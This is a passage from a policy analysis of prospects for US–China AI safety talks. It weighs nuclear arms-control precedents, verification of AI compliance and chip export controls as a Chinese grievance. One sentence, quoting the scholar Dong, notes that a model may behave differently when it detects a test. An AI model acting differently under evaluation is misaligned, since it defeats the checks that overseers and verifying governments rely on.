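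The nuclear record counts against the first part of Dodge and Hochberg's theory. If being behind and willing to cheat made China keen on arms control, it should have welcomed the trilateral talks proposed in 2019. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that inspectors would have made cheating on warheads difficult, and that an AI agreement appeals to China because nobody could check compliance. China's proposed no-first-use treaty fits that answer quite well, because it contains no verification. If that answer is right, Beijing would readily sign broad promises about AI but still refuse to open its data centres, as the three-step argument also predicts.

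Chinese calls for restraint in AI may well be sincere, but they are weak evidence that China would disclose anything in particular. Some observers take them as a sign of real interest in restraint. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning against "reckless competition among countries" in AI. In April two leading Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, called in Washington for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow its development. But China has also called for the abolition of all nuclear weapons for decades while keeping the number of its own warheads secret. The Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* describes a China that wants to shape the rules of future security but avoids commitments on nuclear transparency.

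*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) is the most direct Chinese challenge to the nuclear pattern. Dong Ting, a colleague of Xiao at Tsinghua, writes that governments should cooperate on AI safety without waiting until they trust each other, as they did on Cold War arms control. Outsiders could run repeatable tests, and cryptography could prove which model a company had run without exposing its weights, the numbers that make the model work.

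This argument is striking from a Chinese security scholar because it is close to what American officials have told China about nuclear weapons for years. However, Dong does not accept American tests, and complains that standards written by American institutions protect American firms. Dong also does not rely heavily on the nuclear precedent, warning that arms control inspections offer "only limited guidance" because a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

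Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, worried that governments might agree on rules for AI and then be unable to verify compliance. US nuclear proposals to China failed at an earlier stage, because Beijing would not discuss limits at all. Better verification would address Baker's worry and some of Dong's, but it would not by itself give China a reason to want an agreement.

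### Chips in place of Taiwan

Chip controls could give Beijing a permanent grievance to cite when it does not want to hold AI talks, as arms sales to Taiwan did for nuclear talks. Before the May 2026 summit, a paper from NCAFP (2026), a New York foreign policy organisation, listed both easier access to high technology and restraint on arms sales to Taiwan among China's aims. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that export controls and the blacklisting of Chinese companies had overtaken tariffs as the main complaint. As a gesture of goodwill, Chinese contacts most often asked for companies to be taken off the blacklist.

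China may already have used chips this way at the Geneva talks of May 2024. People familiar with the talks told The Economist that the Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its chip controls. In Singer's milder account, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls removed. In both accounts, China attended but would not discuss the AI risks that the Americans had come to talk about.

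By September 2026 China had dropped the condition, at least for meeting. Huxiu reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip controls were not on the agenda in New York. China still attended, days after the accusations of distillation. It could still suspend the talks later, as it did with nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan, even though most of those sales had not stopped them.

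Chips bear more directly on AI talks than arms sales to Taiwan do on nuclear talks. Stopping an arms sale to Taiwan would not change the number of Chinese warheads, but selling China more advanced chips would help it build better AI. If China demanded chips in return for test results, the demand would be an ordinary bargain and harder to dismiss as irrelevant. Singer thinks Washington should still reject it. China may need the trade less than it did, since Asia Society describes China's shortage of computing power as "a managed condition rather than a crisis".

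If China behaves as it has over Taiwan, it will keep attending talks, complain about chip restrictions each time, and demand concessions on them only when the United States asks for something it does not want to give. Requests for test results or information about computing sites are much more likely to prompt that demand than requests for incident warnings. A new round of US blacklisting shortly before a meeting China did not want would give it a convenient reason to postpone.

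A dispute over Taiwan could also interrupt the AI talks directly, as happened to the climate talks in 2022. But Xi still agreed with Biden on AI and nuclear weapons four months after China suspended the nuclear talks in July 2024.
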